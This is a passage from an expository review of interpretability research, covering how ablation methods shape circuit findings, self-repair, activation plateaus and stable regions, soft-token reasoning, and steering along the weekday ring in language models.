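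Researchers who study which inputs a model relies on met this problem earlier. They delete pixels from an image, or shuffle one column of a table, and measure how much worse the predictions get. If we shuffle heights in a table of medical records, some two-year-olds will be listed as 190 centimetres tall, and the model's errors on those records are little evidence of how it uses height for real patients. Hooker and Mentch criticized shuffling features for this reason, and Li and Janson cite Hase and colleagues (2021) among those who documented the problem.

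One remedy is to draw the new value from those plausible given the other features, such as a height typical of two-year-olds, but this doesn't work well inside a network. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. A value drawn to fit them would be close to the original, and the ablation would remove almost no information. Any replacement that does remove information creates a combination that no input produces, so it should be judged by whether later layers respond to it in a misleading way.

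Another remedy is to train the model with random components switched off, so that it learns to treat a zero output as "no information". This makes zero ablation more accurate, but it also changes the model under study and tends to spread each task over many components.

### How far conclusions about circuits depend on the choice

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers usually ablate everything outside it, so the replacement value affects most of the network. Miller and colleagues listed six choices in designing such a test, including the replacement value, which token positions to ablate, and whether to ablate whole components or only the connections (edges) between them. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

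They then retested the published IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. The score was the circuit's preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's preference. The original researchers had reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole components at particular positions. Ablating edges instead raised the median well above 100%, so the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every position than at particular ones. The score also rose with the number of prompts in the average, and varied widely from prompt to prompt even with the method fixed.

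A toy transformer shows that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues used a network that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its weights were compiled rather than trained, so its algorithm is known. One edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs to the circuit under that method, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so there the edge doesn't belong. Three automatic methods based on resample ablation had seemed to recover the circuit imperfectly, but only because they were scored against the circuit defined by zero ablation. All three perfectly recovered the circuit defined by resample ablation.

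Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Zero ablation is appropriate if an IOI circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation is appropriate if the circuit should only choose between names.

Circuits in newer models can be just as sensitive. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes circuits for completing Python documentation that its researchers had found using activations from altered prompts. Under mean ablation, two of these circuits, one in Gemma-3-1B and one in Llama-3.2-3B, had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the deciding choice was which edges to keep. Keeping all outgoing edges of a circuit's components, rather than only those the algorithm had selected, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage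 points.

Other conclusions hold under both zero and mean ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models of two to four billion parameters. They tested whether a task uses the same parts of the network on each prompt (consistency) and whether removing those parts damages that task more than others (specificity). Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were consistent but not specific, while circuits made of individual neurons were the reverse. The main experiments used zero ablation, and the conclusions held when the researchers repeated the damage tests using each component's mean over altered prompts.

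| Circuits found with the attribution method EAP-IG | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs: extra damage compared with random components | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and MLPs: specificity gap | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Neurons: extra damage compared with random neurons | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Neurons: specificity gap | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |

The specificity gap is how many more points of accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLPs and 0.86 for neurons. Individual figures differed more between the two methods. With a second way of finding circuits, the extra damage from ablating neurons in one Llama model, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy, was 0.49 under zero ablation and 0.36 under mean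 ablation.

These results are compatible with those of Miller and colleagues because the two kinds of test measure different things. Li and Subramani compare one ablation with a similar one, so some of the general disruption cancels out. They also ablate a small part of the network, whereas a test of whether a circuit is sufficient ablates nearly all of the network. *Circuit Condensation* suggests that sensitivity to the replacement value grows with the number of edges ablated. A claim that one set of components matters more than another is therefore safer than a claim that a circuit reproduces 87% of a behaviour. But even when zero and mean ablation agree, they may share an error.

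### Self-repair

An ablation can also mislead because later components respond to it. In IOI, three "name-mover" heads of GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. That name's logit (the score that a model converts into a probability) is normally 2.57 higher than the other name's. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

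Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it in Chinchilla 7B, where disabling one attention layer made another increase its effect. An earlier hypothesis was that models learn self-repair from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Chinchilla's developers trained it without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause.

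Self-repair makes single ablations underestimate the importance of both the name-movers and their backups. The backups compensate when the name-movers are ablated, and ablating the backups has little effect while the name-movers still work. Researchers have also observed self-repair with mean and resample ablation, so more natural replacement values don't solve the problem. An optimal constant might even make it worse, because it is chosen to minimize the loss, and a value that triggers the backups lowers the loss.

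Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each head twice, once in the normal model and once after removing the main heads:

score(u) = effect of ablating u with the main heads removed − effect of ablating u with them present

On IOI, this separated the eight known backups from other heads with an area under the ROC curve of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the normal model reached 0.665. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 0.40, so the response depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage the ablation does. When they removed the name-movers but held the recovered heads at their normal outputs, the model's preference for the right name dropped sharply, so the compensation depends on a change in those heads' outputs.

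It may seem that the backups switch on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they do nothing new. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of its preference for the right verdict. They then expressed any replacement value v for such a neuron as a dose:

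λ = 2(m − v) / d

Here m is the midpoint of the neuron's outputs on the two statements, and d is its output on the opposite statement minus its output on the current one. A dose of 1 gives the normal output, 0 gives the midpoint, and −1 gives the output on the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so each output is 1 away from the midpoint of 4. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which is 4 below the midpoint. On the true statement this is a dose of −4, which replaces the signal for "true" with four times the normal signal for "false". On the false statement it is a dose of +4, which makes the correct signal four times as strong. Mean ablation can also overshoot. If the neuron outputs 5.1 and 4.9 on another pair and its mean over all prompts is 4, the dose on the first statement of that pair is −10.

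Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict at different doses. For 68 of them the contribution followed a sloping line,

contribution = b + γλ

and for 52 of those γ was negative. Such a unit, which they call a counterweight, pushes harder against the verdict as the main neuron's signal gets stronger. Weakening the signal releases the push, which looks like repair. If b = 2 and γ = −2, for example, the unit contributes 0 in a normal run, 2 at the midpoint and 4 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who compared only the normal run with one ablation would take it for a dormant backup, although it followed the same rule throughout.

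In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could affect followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may work by other mechanisms. The experiments on the larger models covered only true-or-false verdicts at a single token position. The line held only for doses between −1 and 1, where the replacement lies between the neuron's two natural outputs. Beyond −1, the response levelled off.

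## What a model does with a state between two others

To find out how a model treats the states between two activations, researchers move from one to the other in small steps and measure the output at each step. They run the model on two prompts and save an activation from each, a and b, usually at the last token after the first layer. They then rerun the first prompt, replacing that activation with m(t), the point a fraction t of the way along the straight line from a to b, and measure how far the final activation moves from its place in the normal run,

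d(t) = ‖F(m(t)) − F(a)‖

Here F stands for all the remaining layers, and the double bars for the length of a vector.

For many pairs of prompts, d stays close to zero at first, rises steeply over a short range of t, and then levels off. At t = 0.3, for example, the model may still give nearly the same output as for a, although the activation has moved 30% of the way to b. If the layers blended a and b in proportion to t, d would rise steadily and the midpoint would give an output about halfway between those for a and b.

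A network with a single number per layer shows how this can happen. Let 0 stand for the first prompt and 1 for the second, and suppose that every layer replaces x with 3x² − 2x³. This leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and pushes every other value between 0 and 1 towards one end. A starting value of 0.4 becomes 0.35 after one layer, 0.28 after two and 0.002 after six. After twelve layers, even 0.49 ends below 0.001. Only a state almost exactly on the boundary at 0.5 gives an intermediate output. In a real network the boundary need not lie at t = 0.5, so the average of two activations can give the output of either one.

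### Plateaus and stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for this behaviour because a theory predicted it. Many researchers think that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. A network that computes with such features should need some way to suppress the noise, so small random changes to a natural activation should have little effect.

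Heimersheim ran the experiments on GPT-2 small with ten-token pieces of web text. He rotated the activation after the first layer towards a random direction while keeping its length constant. The model's predictions hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the tip of the vector by 68% of its length. When he started from random points with the same mean and covariance as natural activations, the predictions began to change immediately. He called the region around a natural activation where predictions hardly change an activation plateau.

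According to the report, there might be a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on any unusual state. In the experiments, activations also left the plateau sooner when turned towards another natural activation than when turned towards a random point, but Heimersheim later noted that he had become less confident in that result.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) interpolated linearly between the activations of pairs of prompts in Qwen2 and OLMo models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Both prompts in one pair began with "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in". In the smallest Qwen2 model, this pair produced the flat, steep, flat curve. The difference between the scores of the two likely next words ("quiet" and "a") followed a similar curve, so the jump was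 a switch from one prediction to the other. A second pair, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", produced a nearly straight line.

Their explanation is that activations fall into stable regions, where small changes barely affect the output. The line from "very" to "in" crosses a boundary between regions, while "mist" and "dust" probably share a region. So a midpoint between two prompts that the model treats alike can give an intermediate output, but a midpoint between two that it treats differently will usually give the output of one of them.

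The researchers tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. In untrained models, the typical curve was close to a straight line. The curve became steeper during training and was steeper in larger models, and the steepening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. In OLMo-7B, maps of flat slices through three activations began as smooth gradients and had broken up into patches with sharp edges by 2.75 trillion training tokens. In these tests, the researchers wrote the second prompt's activation into the context of the first, so even the end of the line was a combination that no prompt produces.

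Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. The curves for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less in the larger Qwen2 models. The researchers suggest that more capable models make finer distinctions. If so, a larger model might separate "mist" from "dust" and pull their midpoint to one side.

### How the layers build a plateau

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the effect through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. Measurements after every layer showed that each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary, much as in the one-number network. The effect depended mostly on the number of layers between the altered activation and the measurement, though early layers contributed somewhat more than late ones.

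To find which component causes the plateaus, they froze the output of either the attention blocks or the MLPs at its average over all the steps from one prompt to the other. Freezing attention changed the curves little, although attention could in principle produce plateaus too, because the softmax that computes attention weights saturates near 0 and 1. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. The test has the weaknesses of mean ablation, since it replaces outputs with averages, but the difference between the two results is large.

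The plateaus were almost unchanged in a version of GPT-2 Large from which other researchers had removed layer normalisation, another possible cause. However, that model was first trained with normalisation and might have kept behaviour it learned then. Shinkle and Heimersheim also measured how strongly each MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. The response peaked at the boundary, where somewhat more of the MLP's units switched on or off than elsewhere.

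Plateaus are different from self-repair, because here the MLPs reduce a small change to the activation itself, layer by layer.

### Natural activations and close imitations

If plateaus surround only natural activations, they could help detect unnatural ones. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They built activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into a few active features. Their best imitations matched natural activations in how often the features occur and in the angles between them.

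They first moved from natural activations towards various targets in steps of 0.5 and noted where the output changed fastest. This happened at step 41 on average for natural targets, 43 for the best imitations and 52 for random points, so the best imitations behaved almost like natural activations in this test. But when they started from the imitations and moved away, they found weaker plateaus than around natural activations.

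*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, by Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), makes the comparison in larger models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They move in a circle around the origin instead of along a straight line, so that every state on the path has the same length. The circle passes through an activation x and is given by

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

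where x̂ is x rescaled to length 1 and u is a perpendicular direction, also of length 1. At θ = 0 this is x, and at 180 degrees it is −x. A block of one or more layers, f, turns the circle into a new closed curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). The researchers measure two things along it:

growth = ‖η(θ)‖ / ‖γ(θ)‖

speed = ‖dη/dθ‖

A growth above 1 means the block lengthens the activation. A low speed means it squeezes neighbouring states together, and a high speed means it spreads them apart. The researchers call a dip in speed, with higher speeds on both sides, an attracting basin.

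The researchers compared natural activations with three kinds of imitation. Norm-matched imitations have random directions and realistic lengths. To make shuffled imitations, the researchers randomly exchanged values between many natural activations, independently for each entry. This keeps the mean and variance of every entry but destroys the relations between entries. Gaussian imitations come from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of natural activations, so they also keep the pairwise correlations.

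Most layers lengthen natural activations modestly, and lengthen the activations in the surrounding region much more. Within the region of modest growth, natural activations often lie at a small local peak. Norm-matched imitations lie outside this region. Shuffled and Gaussian ones fall inside it but usually miss the peak, and many layers shorten them. Shortening is unusual because each layer adds its output to the stream, and even adding a perpendicular vector of length 3 to one of length 10 increases the length to 10.4. To shorten an activation, the layer's output must point partly in the opposite direction.

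Growth alone separates the imitations well at some layers and barely at others. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, Gaussian, best layer | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.965 |
| Growth, Gaussian, worst layer | 0.555 | 0.618 | 0.478 |
| Growth, shuffled, best layer | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Growth, shuffled, worst layer | 0.835 | 0.525 | 0.503 |
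| Barrier between pairs, Gaussian | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Barrier between pairs, shuffled | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

The last two rows come from circles through two activations. Between two natural activations, the speed over several layers rises to a peak, which the researchers call a barrier, with a basin on either side. This is the circular version of the flat, steep, flat curve. Two Gaussian or two shuffled activations mostly share one basin. This difference suggests that the layers actively separate natural activations, and that a state between two of them belongs to one side or the other.

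Imitation activations also behave more naturally as they pass through the network. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted shuffled or Gaussian activations at one layer, their growth gradually approached that of natural activations over the following layers. Norm-matched activations first grew very fast, then very little, and then also approached the natural rate. The researchers interpret this as error correction spread over many layers, which returns stray activations to a natural region. But part of the drift could occur simply because each layer adds its own output, so the inserted vector makes up a shrinking share of the residual stream. An activation that grows at the natural rate also need not represent anything in the original prompt.

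### Moving from an English basin to a Chinese one

Finlayson and colleagues tested whether basins are useful in practice by steering Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. They averaged the layer 16 activations over Wikipedia articles in each language and used the difference between the two averages as the steering vector. A map of the speeds around each activation, with Greek as a third language, showed three basins, each containing the activations from one language. The English basin was the largest.

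A fixed steering strength can leave one activation short of the Chinese basin and push another past it. Their adaptive method instead follows the circle from each activation towards Chinese and stops where the speed is lowest in the next basin. They compared it with the plain difference between centroids and with a fixed strength they tuned on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese, over 10,000 tokens from each source. The rest were neutral tokens such as punctuation.

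| Strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Tuned, fixed | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

On other web text, the adaptive method reduces non-Chinese tokens by 1.6 percentage points (19%) relative to the tuned strength and raises Chinese ones by 3.1 points (4%). On Wikipedia, the source of the tuning data, it gains about one point or less. The basins therefore contain useful information about how far to steer, and the method finds it without any examples of good and bad strengths. The gains are modest, though, and they don't require the basins to attract anything, because a point of lowest speed is a safe distance from the nearest boundary.

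### What a plateau leaves open

A state can have low sensitivity without being in-distribution. Finlayson and colleagues found that a single layer's speed at an activation does not distinguish natural activations from Gaussian or shuffled ones, which also lie in basins. Only the barrier between two activations, measured over several layers, distinguished natural activations from the others.

Layer normalisation offers a more extreme case. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to an activation of length 10 turns the activation by 5.7 degrees. If we first stretch the activation to length 1,000, the same addition turns it by only 0.06 degrees. Components that read the stream through layer normalisation respond mainly to direction, so the stretched activation looks a hundred times more robust, although it lies far outside the natural distribution. Finlayson and colleagues used circles partly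 because very long activations had made straight paths hard to interpret.

Most of these experiments also measure the output at only one token position. Two states on the same plateau give nearly the same prediction for the next token, but they could still differ in information that the model would use several tokens later.

Researchers don't yet agree on why plateaus exist. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the explanation from superposition in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. If a network filters out noise but keeps real features, it should respond sooner to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over two. They turned activations towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the output had clearly changed. They then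 fitted

response = F(w₁·|v₁|ᵖ + w₂·|v₂|ᵖ)

where v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the change that lie along each direction, w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them, and F is some function of the sum. With p = 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as either one alone, and neither is special. With p above 2, the mixture has to be larger to have the same effect, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

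For directions built from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", the median p in Gemma-2-9B was 2.3. It was close to 2 for random directions and for differences between randomly paired activations, so averaging differences alone is unlikely to produce the effect. The result held in all six models. In a small network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as the researchers tested directions further from the true features. Imperfect directions may therefore hide a stronger effect in language models. But the measured effect is small, since at p = 2.3 a mixture needs to be only about 5% larger than a change along one direction.

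Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus might have other causes. Training might make networks robust to small changes, or the layers might return stray activations to a curved manifold without treating any fixed direction as special. The plateaus alone fit both the manifold explanation and the filtering of weak features, but the two have different consequences for a midpoint. Filtering would remove any of the midpoint's features that are too weak to pass, while a return to the manifold may bring it to a natural state that resembles neither prompt.

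### Mixtures of words as input

Researchers can also interpolate before the first layer, by giving the model a mixture of two tokens' embeddings in place of a word. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) moved from "apples" to "bananas" in six models, including Llama 3 8B. When they asked whether the mixture was red, Llama 3's answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no". The answer to whether it was a fruit stayed "yes" throughout. When they asked for its most common colour, Llama 3 and some of the other models answered "green" near the middle, instead of red or yellow.

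Marro and colleagues conclude that these models have knowledge of a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation is that averaging could produce this result without any concept of a fruit in between. Suppose a model gives red, green and yellow probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for apples, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for bananas. If the mixture averages the logarithms of these probabilities, the result after rescaling is 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. Green becomes the most likely color because it is fairly likely for both fruits, while red and yellow are each unlikely for one of them.

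They also tested 50 pairs of objects with four yes-or-no questions each, leaving out cases in which the two questions had different numbers of tokens. In 21% of the remaining cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" at some intermediate point was at least 0.05 outside the range between its endpoint values. The share ranged from 10% in Gemma 2 to 32% in Llama 3. Averaging logarithms can also push a probability outside that range, as when the probability of green rises from 0.3 at both ends to 0.38 in the middle.

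The answers were also far from linear. At its steepest, the typical curve changed about six times as fast as a straight line over the same range. This average probably overstates how often the model switches abruptly, because it includes questions with the same answer for both objects, where the range is small and minor fluctuations have a large effect on the ratio.

### Whether models reason with the whole mixture

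Mixed embeddings have a practical use in models that reason step by step. Such a model normally picks one token at each step and reads it back as input. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, replaced the chosen token with an average of token embeddings, each weighted by the probability the model had given it:

e = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

Researchers mixed token embeddings in the hope that a model could follow several lines of reasoning at once. The method needs no further training, so the model has not been trained on such inputs. Some researchers expect the model to handle them anyway, because every mixture lies inside the convex hull of the token embeddings. But *SofT-GRPO* (2025) notes that some parts of the hull are less usable than others, and that reasoning can degrade or become repetitive when a mixture is too unusual.

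#### Models without training on mixtures

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Soft thinking scored lower on average than ordinary random sampling of tokens in all three models. The gap was 6.4 points for a distilled DeepSeek model, 2.3 for QwQ-32B and 3.8 for Skywork-OR1.

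Across nearly a million reasoning steps of QwQ-32B, the model's prediction from the whole mixture was almost identical to its prediction from the strongest token alone, and often completely different from its prediction from the second-strongest token alone.

That comparison is weaker than it seems, because most of the mixtures are close to a single token. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that the weights in QwQ-32B's mixtures had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as giving one token 95% of the weight and another 5%. They also found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the model's activations for the mixture and for its most heavily weighted token, but almost any network would show high similarity for inputs this close to a single token.

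Balanced mixtures are a better test. Wu and colleagues chose steps at which the two leading tokens pointed to different continuations and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, to see which words were most likely at each layer. Words associated with both tokens became more prominent over the first two or three layers. After that, words associated with the stronger token dominated, and those associated with the weaker token became less prominent.

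Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. According to the logit lens, the model's predictions stayed spread over many words until the last few layers, then narrowed sharply. In an untrained copy, the predictions stayed spread out through the final layer. Across training checkpoints, the narrowing developed gradually, as stable regions do. A model can be confident about the next word for other reasons, so a narrow final prediction doesn't prove that the model reduced the mixture to one of its tokens. Wu and colleagues' comparison of the two tokens is more direct evidence of this.

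The choice of tokens is probably one reason these results differ from the smooth path from apples to bananas. Apples and bananas play almost the same role in a sentence, whereas Wu and colleagues chose tokens that lead to different continuations. Janiak and colleagues found the same contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts, but nobody seems to have tested both kinds of token mixture in one experiment.

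#### Models trained on continuous states

Training can make intermediate states part of a model's ordinary operation. In a method called Coconut, the model takes its final activation as its next input without first choosing a token. This activation need not be a mixture of embeddings, but the model reaches it in normal use, unlike a midpoint constructed by an experimenter. The hope is again that it can represent several possibilities at once.

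Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that this depends on how the training starts. They first applied Coconut to four models already trained on ordinary language, using puzzles that require following a chain of links through a network of made-up categories. Removing the continuous steps lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and GPT-2's accuracy stayed at 99.0%. The model already favoured the final answer at the first continuous step, so it had learned a shortcut and mostly kept that answer through the later steps.

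Small models that learned only from such puzzles behaved differently. A two-layer model solved 94.5% of them with the continuous steps and 13.8% without. Its intermediate states gave the most weight to the correct next link but kept considerable weight on the alternatives. The states were also mixed when the model first learned to solve the puzzles with ordinary tokens, so training on single tokens doesn't always prevent a model from using mixed states. Width also affected how much a model used the continuous steps. A narrower 12-layer model of the same total size hardly used them, solving 72.4% of the puzzles with them and 70.0% without.

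Other researchers have trained existing language models on soft inputs, with results that are harder to interpret. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on token mixtures with added noise. Their models did best when they trained with mixtures and then reasoned with ordinary tokens, so the benefit didn't require mixtures after training. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) trained a small component that lets two models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters reason in embedding space. This raised the chance that at least one of several attempts would be correct, however many attempts the models made. But better scores don't show that a model follows several paths within one state. Wu and colleagues improved soft thinking without training by adding randomness to the weights, which makes different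 attempts follow different paths even if each attempt follows only one.

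## Curved paths between averages and the days of the week

A straight line between two centroids can cross a region where no natural activations lie. A curve that passes through other centroids can avoid that region. The days of the week are the standard test case, because their centroids form a rough ring in calendar order. Researchers disagree about whether the parts of the ring between two days represent anything.

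### Fitting a curve through seven points

Wurgaft and colleagues start with 49 questions of the form "What day is two days after Monday?", which combine seven starting days with one to seven added days. Each day is the right answer to seven of them. They record the activation at the last token after layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and use principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the 64 directions in which the activations vary most. They then average the activations for each answer and join the seven averages, or centroids, with a periodic cubic spline, a closed curve made of cubic polynomials that meet at the centroids with matching slopes and curvatures.

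Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, fit the same kind of curve in the full residual stream and write it as

σ(u_d) = c_d, with u_d = d/7

Here c_d is the centroid for day d, the days are numbered from 0 to 6, and u is the position around the ring from 0 to 1. The data fix the curve only at the seven centroids, called knots. Everywhere else, its position depends on the choice of smooth curve. The order of the days also comes from the data, because the shortest closed route through the centroids visits them in calendar order.

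To steer a prompt about day s, Gupta and colleagues replace its activation a with

x = a + σ(u) − c_s

At a knot, this adds the ordinary difference between two centroids. Between knots, it adds a vector that depends on the fit.

If the centroids were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, while the spline would stay within 0.01 of the circle. The straight line between two neighbouring days would also stay fairly close to the circle, with its midpoint 0.90 from the centre, so curving the path makes much more difference for days that are far apart.

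### The case for a continuous ring

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found weekday rings in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions. They then tested whether models use such rings to answer questions like those above. Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. At the token for the starting day, the researchers changed the ring position to that of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 got only 8 of 49 right, about chance level, so a model can have the ring without being able to do the task.

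Engels and colleagues also wrote in points from all over the disc, both inside and outside the ring. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. But they recorded only the most likely day at each point, so the test could not reveal a state between two days.

Their evidence for continuity is a plot of activations from phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 of Mistral 7B, the early version lies closer to Sunday and the late version closer to Tuesday. This fits a ring on which position represents time, with Monday night falling between Monday and Tuesday. By contrast, the rings they had found with sparse autoencoders had nothing between adjacent days.

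Wurgaft and colleagues tested the effect of moving along the curve on four tasks, which involved adding to weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. For each task, they fitted a second curve through the model's average output distribution for each answer, to describe its natural outputs. They then steered from one centroid to another in 50 steps on 16 prompts.

Moving along the fitted curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, which the paper calls teleportation. Three measures support the same conclusion.

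| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural outputs: curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Distance from natural outputs: straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Match between activation and output distances: curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Match between activation and output distances: straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Closeness to the activation curve (R²): recovered path | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
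| Closeness to the activation curve (R²): straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The first measure sums the distance between the output and the nearest point on the output curve over the 50 steps. The second is the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. For the third, the researchers chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and was scored on outputs, but the path it found bent towards the activation curve.

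These results are good evidence for steering along the curve, but weaker evidence that the arcs between neighbouring days have a meaning of their own. The output curve is also a spline through seven averages, so an output between two days counts as "natural" if it lies close to that fitted curve. The weekday correlation of 0.99 has a similar problem, because most of the points compared were read off the two fitted curves. The ages correlation avoids this by using only centroids, but distances along any two curves that pass through the same values in the same order, with roughly even steps, will correlate strongly.

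The curve from Monday to Thursday also passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it would produce those answers in order even if the points between centroids had no meaning. A chain of short straight lines through the same centroids might do the same. Comparing the curve with a single straight line therefore can't show whether the points between centroids have meaning or whether the path has to curve.

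For some tasks, the two methods also overwrite different amounts of the activation. Straight-line steering replaces all of it, while curved steering replaces only the 64 main directions and leaves the rest of the prompt's activation in place. This should hardly matter for the weekdays, since 49 prompts can differ from one another in at most 48 directions. It could give curved steering an advantage for the ages, which have 909 prompts.

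### Why the layer matters

Layer 28 is close to the output, so we should expect gradual changes there. Suppose the remaining layers only scored each day by how well the activation lines up with it. On the way from Monday to Tuesday, Monday's score minus Tuesday's might fall steadily from 3 to −3. At five evenly spaced points, Monday's share of the two days' probability would then be 0.95, 0.82, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.05. The same smooth change would appear between any two words, even two with nothing in between.

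Gupta and colleagues therefore steered at layer 2, so that later layers could respond. They used 20 sentence templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train", changed the activation at the weekday token, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. As they moved the activation around the ring at constant speed, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, repeating the flat, steep, flat pattern of stable regions seven times. The contrast between slow and fast change grew from layer to layer.

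They found the same difference with the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 gave a stepwise change, while steering the last token at layer 28 gave a smooth one. However, these experiments differ in the token steered as well as the layer. The weekday token carries the starting day, from which the model still has to compute the answer. Steering it produces the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but this falls to zero by layer 22. Steering the last token never works until layer 18 and works 83% of the time by layer 31, when the model has nearly finished computing the answer. The two experiments therefore steer along different rings, one for the day in the question and one for the day in the answer.

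Gupta and colleagues measured sensitivity more directly by computing how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation near the end of the network. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days themselves, so a value of 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
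| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

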